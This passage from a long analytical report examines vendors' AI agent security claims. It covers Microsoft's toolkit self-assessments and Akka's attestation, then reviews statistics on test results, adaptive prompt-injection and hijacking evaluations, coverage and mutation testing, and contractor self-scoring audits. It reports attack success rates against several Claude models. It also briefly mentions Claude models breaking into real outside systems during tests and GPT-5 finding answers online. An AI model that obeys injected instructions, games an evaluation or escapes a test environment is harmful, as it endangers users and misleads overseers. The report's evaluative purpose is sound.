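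That seventh gap may be more important than the miscount. The .NET package can fall back from public-key signatures to HMAC, where both sides share one secret key, so anyone who can verify a signature can also forge one. The fallback is relevant to the requirement to tie each agent's identity to cryptographic credentials, which Microsoft rates fully met. If Microsoft had lowered that rating to "partially met", its totals of 18 and seven would have been correct.

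The assessment also rates requirement D-5, data lineage, inconsistently. The entry rates it "partially met", while the closing section lists it among the Principal-level requirements that are "Met". Even "partially met" may be too generous, because ATF requires tracking where data comes from as it passes through the agent. Microsoft says the toolkit records what the agent did, but not where its training or reference data came from.

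Microsoft concludes that the toolkit meets ATF's requirements for the Senior level, but the Cloud Security Alliance awards levels to agents, not toolkits. To reach that level, an agent needs, among other things, at least four weeks at the Junior level, more than 95% accuracy, a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) and approval from the security team. A toolkit has no accuracy record or time at the Junior level. It can supply controls that a Senior agent needs, but the customer's agent would still have to earn the level.

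Microsoft says that it assessed all 19 subcategories of the NIST framework, but it actually rated the 19 categories, which NIST's document, AI 100-1, divides into 72 subcategories. MEASURE 2 alone has 13 subcategories, which deal with safety, security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact, among other things. Microsoft gives all of them a single rating, "Partially Addressed", so readers can't tell from the score of 12 out of 19 how many of the 72 subcategories the toolkit supports.

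The row for GOVERN 6 is stranger. NIST's GOVERN 6 covers risks from third-party software, data and other parts of the supply chain. Microsoft gives it a different title, about aligning policies with applicable requirements, and rates it fully addressed. The evidence is a list of seven documents in which Microsoft maps the toolkit to other frameworks and official requests. The documents show that Microsoft has thought about the requirements, but they can't show that the toolkit meets them. One of them, the LLM mapping, has the status "Full mapping", which can only mean that every risk has a row, since it lists no risk as fully mitigated.

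The same fault can also receive different ratings. The toolkit builds a baseline of an agent's normal behaviour to detect changes, but it keeps this baseline in memory and loses it when the session ends. Under ATF, Microsoft rates the behavioural baseline "partially met" for this reason. In the NIST mapping, Microsoft rates risk tracking "Fully Addressed", although it lists the lost baselines as a limitation and later as a gap to fix.

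The second agentic mapping seems to undersell the toolkit. It has eleven risks, one more than OWASP's list, and rates eight full and three partial. In it, Microsoft says the toolkit can't generate a software bill of materials and has no built-in approval workflow. But Microsoft credits the toolkit with an approval workflow in the first agentic mapping, and cites code for both features in the LLM mapping. At least some of these pages must be wrong about what the toolkit contains. This looks more like several people writing at different times, without a shared record of the evidence, than a consistent effort to exaggerate.

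The documents are also inconsistent about the audit log. Microsoft says in the MCP mapping that the toolkit removes secrets before writing to the log. In the LLM mapping, it says the gateway records every tool call's parameters unaltered, including any passwords or personal data, and calls the log the most reliable route for a leak because logging is on by default. Both pages are dated April 2026. A customer would need to make a test call with a dummy password and read the log to find out which description fits its installation.

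### What later versions changed

Some of the conflict may come from comparing different versions of the toolkit. The LLM mapping covers version 1.1.0, the ATF assessment covers 3.1.0, and the other two give no version. At least one fault seems to have been fixed between those two versions. In 1.1.0, a customer could disable injection detection by adding an overly broad exception to the detector's allowlist, because the toolkit didn't check the entries. In the assessment of 3.1.0, Microsoft describes the list as validated and frozen, meaning code can't change it after setup.

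The date on the agentic mapping is a poor substitute for a version number. The page is dated March 2026, but it describes encrypted messaging between agents, a feature Microsoft presented as new in version 3.2.0 on 22 April. Somebody evidently edited the page without changing the date, so a reader can't tell which release the ten "Covered" marks describe.

Later releases addressed other weaknesses. In version 3.3.0, Microsoft added a policy pipeline with stages before and after a tool runs and before output leaves the agent, where an output check could run. Version 3.5.0 added spending limits with automatic throttling and kill switches. The release notes up to version 4.1.0, in June 2026, don't mention connecting the injection detector to the base class, although they leave many smaller changes to a separate changelog. According to Microsoft's *Integration Tiers*, developers at one level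 of integration still have to call the rate limiter and the token budget tracker themselves.

The notes also cast doubt on some favourable verdicts. For version 3.6.0, dated 12 May, Microsoft writes that privilege rings, "previously stubs", now enforce real isolation. A stub is a placeholder for code that hasn't been written yet. Execution rings were the basis for the "Covered" mark for unexpected code execution, and part of the evidence for a "fully met" in the ATF assessment. Microsoft had also named them among the toolkit's strongest enforcement in the LLM mapping, the only document that required bypass tests. The toolkit contains more than one piece of ring code, and Microsoft doesn't identify in the release note which pieces were stubs, so the LLM mapping may have been right about the part it examined. Still, the example is a reason for caution about treating the stricter LLM mapping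 as the truth and the other documents as marketing.

Version 4.0.0, released on 1 June, closed authorisation bypasses in a component called the stateless kernel. The agentic mapping opens with a code example in which that kernel blocks an agent from deleting a database. The example may have worked exactly as shown, since a bypass is another way of reaching the same action. It is still the project's clearest case of an accurate demonstration that gives little evidence of whether an attacker would succeed.

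Nearly all of the evidence against Microsoft's claims comes from Microsoft. Few vendors publish the line numbers of their own weak points, and a company that released only the agentic mapping would look better than Microsoft does. Buyers who penalize Microsoft for the disclosure would encourage vendors to report "Covered" and nothing more. Publication also gives outsiders material to examine. In its list of limitations, Microsoft credits the security firm Periculo with finding that a developer can install the toolkit, forget to load any policies, and see the status "governed" on the dashboard while the toolkit allows every action. Microsoft advises using strict mode, which blocks whatever the customer hasn't expressly permitted, and running a command that checks which policies are loaded.

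### Akka's attestation to the same framework

Akka, which sells a platform for building and running agents, took a very different approach to ATF. Its chief information security officer, Michael Nash, signed a statement on 20 April 2026 declaring that Akka is "compliant" and has implemented all 18 of the framework's controls (Nash, 2026, *CSA Agentic Trust Framework Compliance Attestation*). He rates the remaining risk as low for 15 controls and medium for three.

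The number 18 is puzzling because the Alliance's article sets out 25 core requirements. Akka may have merged some of them or worked from another version of the specification, but the attestation doesn't list the 18, identify the edition it follows, or name the three medium-risk controls. It describes agent identities, limits on tools, human oversight and audit logs in some detail, but doesn't mention circuit breakers, rate limits or undoing an agent's actions, all of which are among the Alliance's requirements.

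As evidence, Nash cites architecture documents and internal records, such as Akka's register of agents and the charter of its AI review board, but no code references or test results. He also offers a SOC 2 Type II report to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. In this type of report, an outside auditor examines how a service company's controls worked over a period. This is third-party evidence, which Microsoft's four mappings lack. But Nash says the report covers the security and availability of the platform's infrastructure, so it may not show whether an agent can get past its tool restrictions.

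On the kill switch, Nash states that human operators can halt an agent at any point in a workflow and that the platform logs each intervention. This may be true, and the product may be better than Microsoft's, but a reader of the attestation can't tell whether anything besides an operator can trigger the halt, or how long it takes. With Microsoft's toolkit, an engineer can open the file, find what calls the switch, and time it.

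Akka's document does have advantages. It names a responsible person, states a conclusion without a disclaimer and commits the company to an annual review, so a customer who relied on it would know whom to hold accountable. Before relying on it, the customer should at least ask for the list of 18 controls, the ATF edition, the product version and a demonstration of a blocked tool call.

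## What passing tests can and cannot show

A demonstration of a blocked tool call shows that one request, sent to one installation with particular settings, got the expected refusal. If a vendor claims that its agent can never run an unapproved tool, a single unapproved call disproves the claim. Even many refusals cannot prove it, because the next request may be different, but they are still evidence, and under certain conditions a tester can calculate how strong that evidence is.

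### How much a clean run shows

Suppose a safeguard fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently and at random. Each input has a probability of 1 − p of passing, so the probability that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

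(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A safeguard with a failure rate above this bound would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug expected to cause irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a small trial that a treatment is harmless. They accept looser confidence levels in early trials because larger trials will follow,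 but a customer who installs a product based on the vendor's tests usually has no larger trial to wait for.

The test suites in Microsoft's toolkit are about as small. Microsoft describes a testing utility with eight built-in attack vectors and cites a benchmark of 30 scenarios in the NIST mapping. If the toolkit passed all eight, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 31%; if it passed all 30, about 9.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 passes without a failure.

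Even these bounds overstate what the toolkit can show, because they assume random draws, and people normally choose attack scenarios by hand. Scenarios can also overlap, and 30 variations on one attack provide little more evidence than one test. Repeating a scenario adds nothing if the safeguard is a fixed rule, which gives the same answer every time. A language model's answers vary, so repetition is useful, but it only measures the failure rate on that input.

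### Attackers choose their inputs

The bound suits faults that people run into by chance, but an attacker could trigger the fault in the invoice agent's unchecked overnight jobs on purpose. If one request in 10,000 came through an overnight job, a tester drawing requests at random would almost certainly see no failures. An attacker who found out about the scheduler would use it for every request and succeed each time. The failure rate would go from 0.01% to 100% without any change to the product, so no bound calculated from random requests could have protected the customer.

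Attackers who don't know of a weakness can still get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table applies the same arithmetic to test suites of various sizes, assuming the true failure rate is as high as the bound allows.

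| Tests passed, with no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 110 | 2.7% | 93% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Real attempts aren't fully independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual rates were probably lower because attackers succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail in others however often they try.

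An average attack success rate can hide differences between scenarios. A 1% rate could mean that attacks succeed once in 100 attempts in every scenario, or that they succeed every time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. In the second case, retrying doesn't help an attacker in the other 99, but anyone who finds the weak scenario can exploit it at will. If a vendor reports only the average, customers can't tell which case applies.

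The arithmetic also matters when a vendor sets the pass mark. Microsoft's RAMPART, a framework for writing safety tests for agents, can run a test many times and pass it if enough of the runs are safe. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) gives the example of a rule that an action "must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs". An agent that just meets this rule fails one time in five, so an attacker with ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success. Short trials are also noisy. An agent that is safe in only 70% of runs would still have about a 38% chance of meeting the 80% rule in a ten-run trial. An 80% rule may be fine for catching a drop in quality between releases, but it would be a poor standard for an agent that can send money.

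### Fixed and adaptive tests

In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, attackers who adapted to a defence usually succeeded far more often than results on fixed test sets had suggested. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports one of the largest gaps. CAISI staff tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated workplace, and measured how often instructions planted in the agent's data made it carry out a malicious task. The strongest attack from an existing public test set worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated settings that they had not been designed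 for.

Add-on defences show a similar pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several of them on a small open model. On average, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. The gap was 20.1 percentage points on this model and 11.5 on another. Because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, the researchers ran them on only 40 vulnerable cases, which may exaggerate the difference.

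*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that one filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% of adaptive attacks succeed. With the same filter on the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash, no fixed attacks and only 4.6% of adaptive attacks succeeded. The adaptive attacks occasionally did worse than the fixed ones, especially against weak defences that the fixed attacks already beat. Perhaps most useful for buyers, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no added defence. A vendor could therefore test a useless filter on that model and report a nearly perfect score.

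Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, reports how Claude Fable 5.1 performed against both fixed and adaptive attacks. On a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from public competitions, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker, which learns from its results, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then used it on Fable 5.1 in the same scenarios. Overall, 9.3% of its attempts succeeded, and in 31 of the 40 scenarios at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. A stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, raised these figures to 56.9% and 38 scenarios. Detectors that check for injected instructions, which Anthropic runs in many of its products, reduced the stronger version's success rate to 12.8%, but it still succeeded at least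 once in 36 scenarios.

Another model, Claude Opus 5, had a failure rate of 2.7% against the first version of the attacker and 90.9% against the second, in the same 40 scenarios and without the extra detectors. A vendor that had stopped testing after the first version could have truthfully reported a low failure rate under adaptive testing. A buyer therefore needs to know how much time and access the testers had, as well as whether they adapted their attacks.

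Anthropic regards the stronger test as a stress test, not an estimate of the danger in ordinary use. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and repeated attempts make detection more likely, so it is reasonable to object to treating 56.9% as a forecast. But an attacker can install open-source software such as Microsoft's toolkit and practise on a private copy, where the intended victim can't detect the attempts.

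Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. Participants successfully attacked every model, although some were much more resistant than others. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A vendor that tests its product on a resistant model may therefore learn little about how well the product will resist attacks when customers choose a weaker model.

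### When a true result stops applying

A vendor can report a test accurately and still mislead a customer who deploys the model differently. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on (which lets it reason at length before answering), a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

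Test results also depend on the model's settings. Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 19% of attempts with thinking on and 40% with it off. In the browser test in its September system card, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios. No attack succeeded with "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, on, but attacks succeeded in ten scenarios with the safeguards off. A customer can rely on the auto mode result only if they have auto mode on, and only for similar attacks, because Anthropic had developed the test's attacks against an older model.

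Testers can also be wrong about the settings they used. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier results for Claude models were labeled "without thinking" when thinking had been on. Anthropic's software had started turning thinking on by default, and the testers hadn't set it explicitly. The attacks and success counts were real, but they came from a different configuration than the one on the label.

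It can be unclear which model a test measured. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects certain cybersecurity content in a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered in the test with the stronger attacker. The overall scores of 9.3% and 56.9% are therefore useful to customers with the same classifier and fallback, but they are weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself. The lack of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 is also hard to interpret, because the classifier doesn't divide requests at random and may have left it with the easier ones.

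Changing the test set can change a score even if the model stays the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts for attacks on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic put the rate at 4.8%. The test set may not explain the whole difference, since Anthropic also changed how its classifiers worked during testing. A buyer who compared one vendor's score from before the benchmark changed with another's from afterward could easily choose the wrong product.

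Testers are sometimes wrong about their test environment. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a challenge from a set of 40 hacking tasks by finding the answer online, so those passes were weak evidence of its hacking ability. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet. According to Anthropic, external evaluators caught these incidents, which its own alignment evaluations had missed.

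### Coverage and mutation testing

Vendors that can't test every input sometimes report code coverage, which is how much of their code the tests run. In the invoice vendor's `call_tool`, with the list switched on, one request for an approved tool and one for a forbidden tool would run every line. An overnight job containing only `read_invoice` would run every line of the scheduler. The vendor could report 100% coverage of both functions even though the scheduler has no check, because coverage measures only code that exists. Tests could also run every line of Microsoft's injection detector, even though no adapter called it in version 1.1.0.

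Mutation testing measures whether tests fail when the code has a fault. A program makes many small changes to the code, called mutants, and reruns the tests on each. If every test still passes on a mutant, the tests have missed that fault. One mutant of `call_tool` might delete the line that raises the error, so that the product logs a refusal and then runs the tool anyway. A test that looks only for the log entry would still pass, and the engineers would learn that they also need to test whether the tool ran. But mutation testing wouldn't reveal the missing check in the scheduler either, because there is no check to alter.

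Research on coverage has produced mixed results. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) describes an early study of one industrial program with known faults, which found coverage to be "a sensible and practical measure of test effectiveness". But larger test suites tend to run more code and find more faults, so coverage can look useful merely because it rises with suite size. When Inozemtseva and Holmes later compared suites with the same number of tests, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness, according to *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021).

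Test coverage appears even more weakly linked to faults in finished software. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) analyses 680 data points from industry and finds that the share of statements covered explains about 3% of the variation in defects. This could be partly because developers write more tests for code they expect to cause trouble. Kochhar and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), found a moderate and a strong correlation between coverage and the ability of tests to find faults in two large systems. Across projects, however, they found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs after release.

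Mutation scores seem to be a better guide. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, Chekam and colleagues found that mutation scores were more closely related to fault detection than other kinds of coverage, and that detection improved significantly only once coverage was high. But mutants are small edits to the code, and real faults don't always resemble them. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) cites earlier studies in which about 27% of real faults had no counterpart among the mutants that tools commonly generate.

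Many vendors now ask language models to write their tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs. Each model wrote tests for both the buggy and the corrected code. When the models worked from the corrected code, coverage and mutation scores were useful signals of which models' tests would catch the bug if somebody introduced it later. When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage did not reliably indicate whether the tests would expose the bug. Unlike the studies of human-written tests, this one found little sign that suite size distorted the results.

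A vendor is in the second situation if it gives a model an existing access check that is faulty and asks for tests. The model may write tests that expect the faulty behaviour, so they pass. Zhao and colleagues used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at working out what the code was supposed to do. Giving the model the written requirement as well as the code would still be safer.

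### What a proof covers

Formal verification can cover every input at once. Engineers state a property of a program mathematically and use software to check a proof that the program has it. For the invoice agent, the property might be that the product never runs a tool that is missing from the approved list, whatever text the model writes. The engineers don't need to predict what an attacker might do, because the proof covers any text the model could write.

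To prove this property, they would have to account for every place in the code that runs a tool. The last line of `call_tool` can run a forbidden tool only if `enforce_list` is off, so the proof would have to assume that the setting is on. The original scheduler runs the tool without comparing it with the list, so the proof would fail there. An engineer searching by hand might overlook the scheduler, but the checking software would reject a proof that skipped it, because the proof would be incomplete.

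The proof would still assume that the operating system works correctly, that nobody tampers with the list, and that no other code can reach the tools directly. The last assumption is hard to justify in a large program written in a flexible language such as Python, so designers who want a proof often put the enforcement in a small, separate component. The engineers could also prove the wrong property. For example, a proof about which tools run would stay valid even if `read_invoice` could release payments.

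Proving something similar about the language model is much harder. The rule about tools compares a name with a list, but nobody has a precise definition of "ignores malicious instructions" that covers every possible email or invoice. The same sentence can be a legitimate request when it comes from the user and an attack when it appears in a supplier's document. The model's behaviour also comes from billions of learned numbers rather than a few lines of code that an engineer can reason about. Researchers can prove narrow properties of some neural networks, such as that small changes to an image won't alter its classification, but these are far simpler than what a buyer of an agent wants to know.

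Developers can therefore get more certainty by limiting what the model can do than by trying to guarantee what it will decide. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES as using information flow control to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically. Information flow control tracks where data came from and restricts what it can influence. It could, for instance, stop text from an unknown sender from determining where a payment goes. Fixed rules like these can be wrong, but engineers can state them exactly and try to prove that the software follows them. The rules can also block useful work, since an invoice from a new supplier is supposed to influence where the money goes.

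### Why testing is still worth doing

A vendor needs tests to check whether an agent reads invoices correctly and drafts payments to the right supplier, because a proof that the agent can't call `send_payment` doesn't cover either. These tests are practical to run whenever the code changes, and Microsoft designed RAMPART for this purpose. When a specialist team finds a successful attack, engineers can turn it into a test and run it on every later version. They can also write tests after an incident, first to reproduce it and then to check whether the fix also stops variations of the attack.

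Such tests are good at catching regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. A fixed test set helps here, because if the attacks were new each time, engineers couldn't easily tell whether the product had got worse or the attacks had got better. If version 3.3 refuses an overnight job containing `send_payment` and version 3.4 runs it, they know that a change between the two versions broke the check. Coverage is also more useful in day-to-day engineering than as a claim to customers. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* reports that at Google, where engineers routinely see coverage figures, Ivankovic and colleagues found strongly positive opinions among developers and measurable improvements in test quality.

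Outsiders can also repeat a vendor's tests, which they can't do with most of its other evidence. If the vendor publishes its tests along with the version and settings, a customer can run them on its own installation, where a missing policy or disabled check is likely to cause a failure. Publishing the tests does make it easier for the vendor to tune the product to them. The customer can guard against this by writing a few cases from its own procedures and keeping them from the vendor, much as CAISI held back some of its tasks.

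## Self-reported security compared with outside checks

A customer can rerun a vendor's published tests but can rarely inspect the vendor's network, which holds the source code, the staff accounts and, at an AI developer, the model weights. The customer has to take the vendor's word for the network's security or rely on somebody who has inspected it. The fullest record of how self-assessments compare with inspections comes from American defence contractors, who grade their own security for the government. Government inspectors have checked a few hundred of them.

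Many of these companies hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as technical data about weapons. This information is not secret, but the government must still protect it. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, GAO, the Defense Department (DoD) requires the companies to meet 110 security requirements for protecting CUI. The requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, the publication on which the Canadian assessment procedures are based. GAO reports that about 200,000 companies supply the department, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses.

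### How the score works

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, with the largest deductions for the most dangerous gaps. The deductions can total more than 110, so the score can be negative, with a minimum of −203 according to BDO's *Closing the Gaps*. A company could meet 80 of the 110 requirements and still score −40 if the 30 it missed were worth five points each.

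Companies get almost no partial credit. One exception is multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company that uses it only for remote users and administrators loses three points instead of five.

The total doesn't show how many requirements are missing or which ones. A score of 51 could mean 13 gaps or about 50. DoD's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) requires a contractor with fewer than 110 points to write a plan for closing its gaps, so a contractor that reports 70 is admitting that it has gaps, and the low score isn't a sign of dishonesty. If an inspector finds a missing safeguard, the contractor's score was wrong only if the contractor had counted that safeguard as present.

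DoD (2020) assigns "Low" confidence to these scores because contractors produce them themselves. For a medium-confidence score, government staff review the contractor's security plan, and for a high-confidence score, they verify the safeguards on site or by video. BDO notes that the government's award criteria now favour higher scores, which gives contractors a reason to decide doubtful cases in their own favour.

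### The Inspector General's audits

The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), examined contractors' networks before the score existed. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired or involved no CUI, or because the CUI was kept on government systems. They then added one company from an earlier audit to see whether it had fixed its faults. One of these ten turned out to use government equipment, and the auditors found weaknesses in the networks of all nine remaining companies.

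Some of the companies had the right safeguards but barely used them. One had installed a tool for recording user activity on only 18 of more than 200 devices. The same company locked accounts after three failed logins but allowed three more attempts every 25 minutes, so an attacker could keep guessing passwords indefinitely. Another left idle computers unlocked for an hour because employees had complained about retyping their passwords. In a mapping that records only whether a safeguard exists, the activity recording and the account lockout would probably count as met.

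The contractors in the 2019 audit hadn't yet scored themselves, but they had accepted a contract clause that required them to implement SP 800-171. The audit therefore compares what they agreed to do with what they did. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) is a better source for comparing self-assessments with outside checks. Auditors selected 15 of 15,187 research contracts and examined ten contractors, all of which had assessed themselves, and again found weaknesses at every one.

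| Weakness | 2019 audit (9 networks) | 2022 audit (10 contractors) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in multifactor authentication | 7 | 4, including weak passwords |
| Weak passwords | 7 | included above |
| Slow repair of known vulnerabilities | 6 | 3 |
| Unprotected removable media, such as USB drives | 6 | 5 |
| Poor locking of idle sessions or after failed logins | 8 | no figure |
| Unused accounts still active | no figure | 4 |
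| Unencrypted workstations | no figure | 2 |
| Gaps in physical security | 2 | 2 |

The lower numbers in the 2022 audit don't show that contractors improved, because the two audits covered different kinds of company and partly different safeguards. The auditors also hand-picked both samples, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for contractors in general. The counts themselves are imprecise, since the 2019 summary lists seven contractors with gaps in multifactor authentication but the detailed findings describe gaps at all nine.

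The finding of weaknesses at all ten contractors in the 2022 audit also depends partly on how the auditors read the requirements. Five of the ten had written policies on USB drives and similar devices but no software to enforce them. Navy officials and the department's research office replied that SP 800-171 doesn't require a technical barrier. DoD OIG agreed that non-technical measures can count, but held that a policy can't stop someone who intends to steal data. This was the only fault the auditors found at two of the ten, so if the officials were right, the auditors found weaknesses at eight.

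The dispute matters most for five contractors that DoD OIG singles out for having faults despite relatively high self-scores. DoD OIG blacked out the scores. Two of the five had only the removable-media fault, and a third had a single gap, in monitoring physical access to its buildings. Calling those three self-assessments worthless would be harsh.

The other two companies were much worse. One had switched off its firewall's logs and alerts, partly because the administrator trusted the few people using the system, and hadn't run a virus scan in 30 days. The second scanned for vulnerabilities only when it saw a need, and hadn't installed fixes suppliers released in 2017 and 2019. DoD OIG concludes that relying on self-assessments is "not an effective method" for determining compliance. These two cases support that conclusion well, but without the scores, a reader can't tell how many of the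 faults the companies had already declared.

The faults had gone unnoticed because few officials checked for them. In the 2022 audit, the department had not verified the safeguards at eight of the ten contractors, and four of the ten contracting officers hadn't asked for the company's security plan. A Navy representative responsible for four of the contractors checked only that they had policies. In the 2019 audit, an Army representative didn't know the contract clause on cybersecurity, and contracting offices couldn't always tell which of their contracts involved CUI, so they couldn't always decide which contractors' claims to check.

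Inspection got some faults fixed quickly. After the auditors' virtual visits in 2021, the contractor with the old virus scan began scanning daily and turned its alerts back on, and two others automated their handling of unused accounts. The department itself moved more slowly. DoD OIG's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarizes five audits of 29 contractors. In October 2023, 24 recommendations about the department's oversight of contractors were still open, some after four years.

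### The department's own assessors

The department also has a team that carries out full assessments, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions* reports that John Ellis, an official at DIBCAC's parent agency, said only about 25% of companies had met all 110 requirements in roughly 300 assessments. About 20,000 companies had filed scores by then, and Ellis said those scores suggested the opposite, with many of them "very, very, very high". One company the assessors visited had scored around −200, meaning it met almost none of the requirements, but later raised its score to a positive two-digit number.

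Ellis compared the 300 companies that DIBCAC had assessed with a different group, the 20,000 that had scored themselves. DIBCAC doesn't choose companies at random. According to DoD, it gives priority to contractors on critical programmes, to threats and incidents, and to requests from the department's leaders, and the 357 organisations it had assessed by October 2024 included the largest contractors. Large companies can afford better security than most, while companies assessed after an incident may have worse. Ellis extrapolated from the 25%, but it could be too high or too low for contractors as a whole.

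A company can also fall short of full compliance by missing only a few of the 110 requirements. Smithers' *Top Ten CMMC Controls Not Met*, a consultancy's account of DIBCAC data, reports 883 unmet requirements in 117 of the most thorough assessments between 2019 and 2022. The average company therefore missed about 7.5 requirements and met around 93% of them. If each unmet requirement had taken five points off the score, the average score would have been about 72. Most of these companies weren't fully compliant, but few can have scored near −200.

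The unmet requirements were often important. The October 2022 presentation *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) ‐ Assessments* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists the ten that assessors most often found unmet. Encryption that meets the federal standard comes first, then multifactor authentication, correcting flaws, assessing risk and scanning for vulnerabilities. Three of the other five concern audit logs.

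A company can report an inflated score in good faith, because several items on the list are easy to get wrong. It may encrypt its data and believe that it meets the first requirement, without knowing that the encryption software needs a particular government validation. Other items require ongoing work, such as reviewing logs or rehearsing the response to an attack. A company could have been doing that work when it scored itself and stopped six months later.

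### What contractors say about their own scores

Two 2026 surveys, sponsored by CyberSheath and Kiteworks, asked contractors directly about their scores. Both companies sell products or services that help contractors comply, so alarming results are good for their business. Kovacs (2026) covers both surveys in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*.

CyberSheath's May 2026 survey covered 302 contractors, whose average self-score was +51, up from +33 a year earlier. Over the same year, the share with high confidence in their self-assessment fell from 89% to 65%. Cybersecurity Dive puts that share at 94% for 2024. Only 1% said they were fully ready for an outside assessment. Scores may have risen while confidence fell because companies learn what the requirements involve as they work on them, in which case the lower confidence would be a good sign. But the respondents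 may also have been different companies from one year to the next.

Even an average of +51 is well short of the 88 points (80% of the total) that a company needs for a conditional pass under the department's certification rules. A company that passes conditionally has 180 days to close the remaining gaps. The average suggests that many contractors are willing to report low scores, unless those who answer surveys are more candid than the rest.

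Kiteworks surveyed 273 contractors and found 96% confident that their score would hold up under scrutiny, which is hard to reconcile with CyberSheath's 65%. The wording may explain some of the difference, since CyberSheath asked about being "highly confident" and Kiteworks about being "confident". Timing may also have contributed. CyberSheath ran its survey before July 2026, when the department suspended its plan to make outside assessments compulsory for many contractors. Kiteworks asked about the response to the suspension, so its respondents may have felt surer of their scores because they no longer expected an outside check soon.

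Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* compares that 96% with the 29% of contractors that have both a current score on file and a FedRAMP-authorised platform, and concludes that fewer than three in ten can fully support their claim. But the FedRAMP rule applies to contractors that keep CUI with a cloud provider, and it also accepts equivalent security. A contractor that keeps CUI on its own servers might not need such a platform. Kiteworks sells a platform for exchanging sensitive data, so it has a commercial interest in this definition of proof.

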